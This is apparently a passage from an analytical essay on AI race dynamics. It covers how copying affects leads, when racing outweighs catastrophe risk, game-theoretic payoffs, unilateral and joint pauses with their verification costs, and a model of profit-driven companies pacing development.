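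In the example, a leader advancing at 14 points a year takes 12 months to gain its next 14 points, and could then stop for 6.7 months before the follower caught up. If it doubles its speed, it gains those points in six months and can stop for 10.7 months. Doubling the speed therefore adds four months of pause but takes six months off the time to get there. If the follower copied nothing and advanced at the leader's old speed, the pause would grow by the full six months. Copying makes the added pause shorter because the follower picks up part of whatever the leader gains.

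Racing first and pausing later could still be better if the later months are more useful, since safety researchers would then have stronger models to study and to help with the work. Abiri replies that researchers already have full access to today's best models and still struggle with problems such as deception, so they lack understanding rather than access. This reply is unconvincing because stronger models might provide that understanding.

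Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a better objection to the plan of racing ahead and then pausing. Preventing misuse or a preventive war also takes laws, institutions and agreements between governments, which better AI can't speed up nearly as much as technical research. The plan also depends on the leader stopping once it is ahead, when its rivals are still advancing and its own systems are most valuable.

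### What the gain from racing has to outweigh

The earlier calculation of how much risk a country could justify by hurrying treated a future under the rival as worthless. A more general version lets part of the future's value survive a rival's victory:

gain from racing = rise in the chance of being first × chance that being first is decisive × share of the future's value that depends on who wins

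Take the last factor as given, at 0.2. It is a judgement about politics and ethics, and no record of AI leads can settle it. If racing raises a country's chance of being first by 0.2, the result depends on whether being first is decisive:

| Chance that being first is decisive | Gain from racing | Net result if racing adds one percentage point of catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.2% | +2.2% |
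| 0.1 | 0.4% | −0.6% |

The percentages are shares of the future's value, and a catastrophe is assumed to destroy all of it. With these numbers, one more percentage point of catastrophe risk is worth accepting only if the chance that being first is decisive is above 25%.

The size of the future doesn't affect whether the gain from racing outweighs the added risk. If the future's value is V, racing adds 0.032V or 0.004V and the added risk subtracts 0.01V, so V cancels when the two are compared. Effects that don't grow with V, such as the price of data centers or earlier cures for people now alive, don't cancel, but they matter less the larger the future is.

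Multiplying by the chance that a typical first place is decisive would overstate the value of racing. Many of the extra wins that racing produces will be narrow ones that the country would otherwise have narrowly lost, and these are the least likely to be decisive. The earlier table avoids this problem because it gives the rise in the chance of a decisive lead directly. If an extra month raises that chance by 13 percentage points, it is worth 2.6% of the future's value. If it raises the chance by 2.5 points, it is worth 0.5%, which is too little to offset one percentage point of added risk.

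### How the rival's reaction changes the result

The calculation also assumes that the rival doesn't respond. If the rival speeds up just as much, the chance of being first goes back to where it started, but both sides have taken on extra risk.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set this out as a game between two countries. They start with the payoffs that a supporter of racing might assume, then revise two of them. The payoffs to one country are:

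| This country | Rival | Supporter's payoff | Revised payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 1 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |

Under the payoffs that supporters of racing assume, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower payoff to both sides racing, because it is dangerous, and to racing alone, because the winner may not get a decisive advantage. They conclude that with these payoffs, racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

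That is true only in a narrow sense. With the revised payoffs, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and remains better if the rival races. A country that couldn't influence its rival would therefore have no reason to hold back. If the rival has a 40% chance of racing when the country holds back, holding back is worth 1.8 on average. Racing is worth less only if it raises the rival's chance of racing above 60%.

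The case for restraint depends heavily on whether racing provokes the other side. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it does, because it persuades rivals that they must race to avoid being dominated. They also expect cooperation to bring benefits of its own, which would raise the payoff when both sides hold back. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. The payoff numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

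### What happens if one side pauses

Slowing down became a serious proposal in September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. The usual objection was that a slowdown would help China, as in Leavy's (2026) UnHerd opinion piece, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Bauschard (2026) criticizes the race narrative in *The Race to What?*, asking how large a lead has to be and for how long, but agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

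Fast copying supports both sides of this dispute. Putting the steady gap into the catch-up formula gives the longest pause a leader can take before it is overtaken:

longest pause = (1/d) × ln(v/a)

Here v is the leader's speed before the pause, a is the follower's speed from its own research, and d is the rate of copying. With v at 14 and a at 8, doubling d from 1 to 2 cuts the steady lead from 6 points to 3, and the longest pause before the follower catches up from 6.7 months to 3.4. The easier it is to copy the leader, the less a leader gains by racing and the less time it has if it stops alone. A single company has less time than a country, because its closest rivals are often only weeks behind.

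A pause that both sides keep can last longer. Gan calculates the chance of catastrophe under several policies, with safety research continuing during the pauses:

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |

A 12-month pause brings about the same reduction whether or not the follower joins. But the leader can pause alone for at most 12 months in this scenario, so the larger reductions from longer pauses require both to stop.

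The percentages depend on Gan's assumptions and shouldn't be read as forecasts. Gan assumes that the leader's program at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and that the danger from both countries ends when the first one reaches AI that surpasses top experts in every field. If the second country's program stays dangerous until it reaches that level too, a joint 24-month pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

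Slowing down without stopping can backfire. In Gan's scenario, a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk gets too high raises the overall chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because the delay comes late, when models are most dangerous, and gives the follower time to catch up. Spreading the delay over the whole period works much better. If the leader spends 5% of its compute on capability research and 25% on safety throughout, the chance falls to 41%.

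### Why close rivals find a joint pause harder to keep

Each side in a joint pause has to worry that the other will secretly continue. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating successfully is worth 3.2, and being caught in time restarts the race, which is worth 1. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught reaches 32%:

0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

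Inspectors have to find cheating before the follower catches up with the frozen frontier. A follower that began cheating at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that began a year in would need only 8.6 months, and one that began after two years only 5.7. Inspectors then have to work faster, which costs more. With Gan's illustrative costs, the agreement costs more than it is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to almost 32 months.

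Closer rivals are harder to deter. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's baseline cost, neither side would pay for that much monitoring.

When the two countries are exactly level, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once, so an agreement to pause can work only if a small lead brings little advantage. In Gan's example, the agreement can't even start if six months of progress would be decisive, but it can last about a year if a decisive lead takes 12 months of progress. So if Abiri is right that short leads bring little advantage, racing is less attractive and a joint pause is easier to keep.

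### When competing companies would hold back by themselves

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask whether two companies that care only about profit could slow down without a government forcing them. In their model, each company chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed fraction g of full speed. Once the more capable company's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits.

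A company with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profits in proportion to

e<sup>αA − βB</sup>

where α is larger than β. Its own progress raises its profits and its rival's progress lowers them, but both earn more if they advance together. Fudenberg and Koh then compare racing with "pacing", in which the companies end up advancing only as fast as safety does. They summarize the danger of racing in one number, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as costly as the true, changing rate.

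| Rate of disaster | What self-interested companies can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth the companies get by racing together instead of pacing together. Below it, the danger is too small to be worth avoiding. The upper limit is the profit growth a company gives up when it slows down alone. Above it, the danger is so great that a company gains by slowing for a while even if its rival keeps racing. With α at 2, β at 1 and safety moving at half speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety moves at 90% of full speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to make the companies hold back.

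Between the limits, both companies would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. A public commitment or an agreement could lead both to pace in this range, because it only has to change what they expect of each other.

In the pacing outcome, a company that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up. The leader has to accept losing its lead, which is easier when the lead is small. If AI has already moved too far beyond what is safe, the leader may prefer to keep racing.

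The model leaves out two things that matter for winner-takes-all arguments. It has no prize for being first, so it doesn't cover a race in which the winner could take control of everyone else. It also has no copying by rivals, so a company that breaks away keeps any lead it gains. Adding copying would probably make restraint easier, since a company that broke away would soon lose part of its lead.

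Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a company can hide its progress for L months, it can get ahead by L(1 − g) months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. If safety moves at half of full speed (g = 1/2), a seven-month delay like GPT-4's would give the company a lead of three and a half months of progress. When the danger is moderate, companies can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. When the danger is above the upper limit, they can sustain it with any delay. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR track companies' unreleased models, so that a company that started racing would lose its head start.
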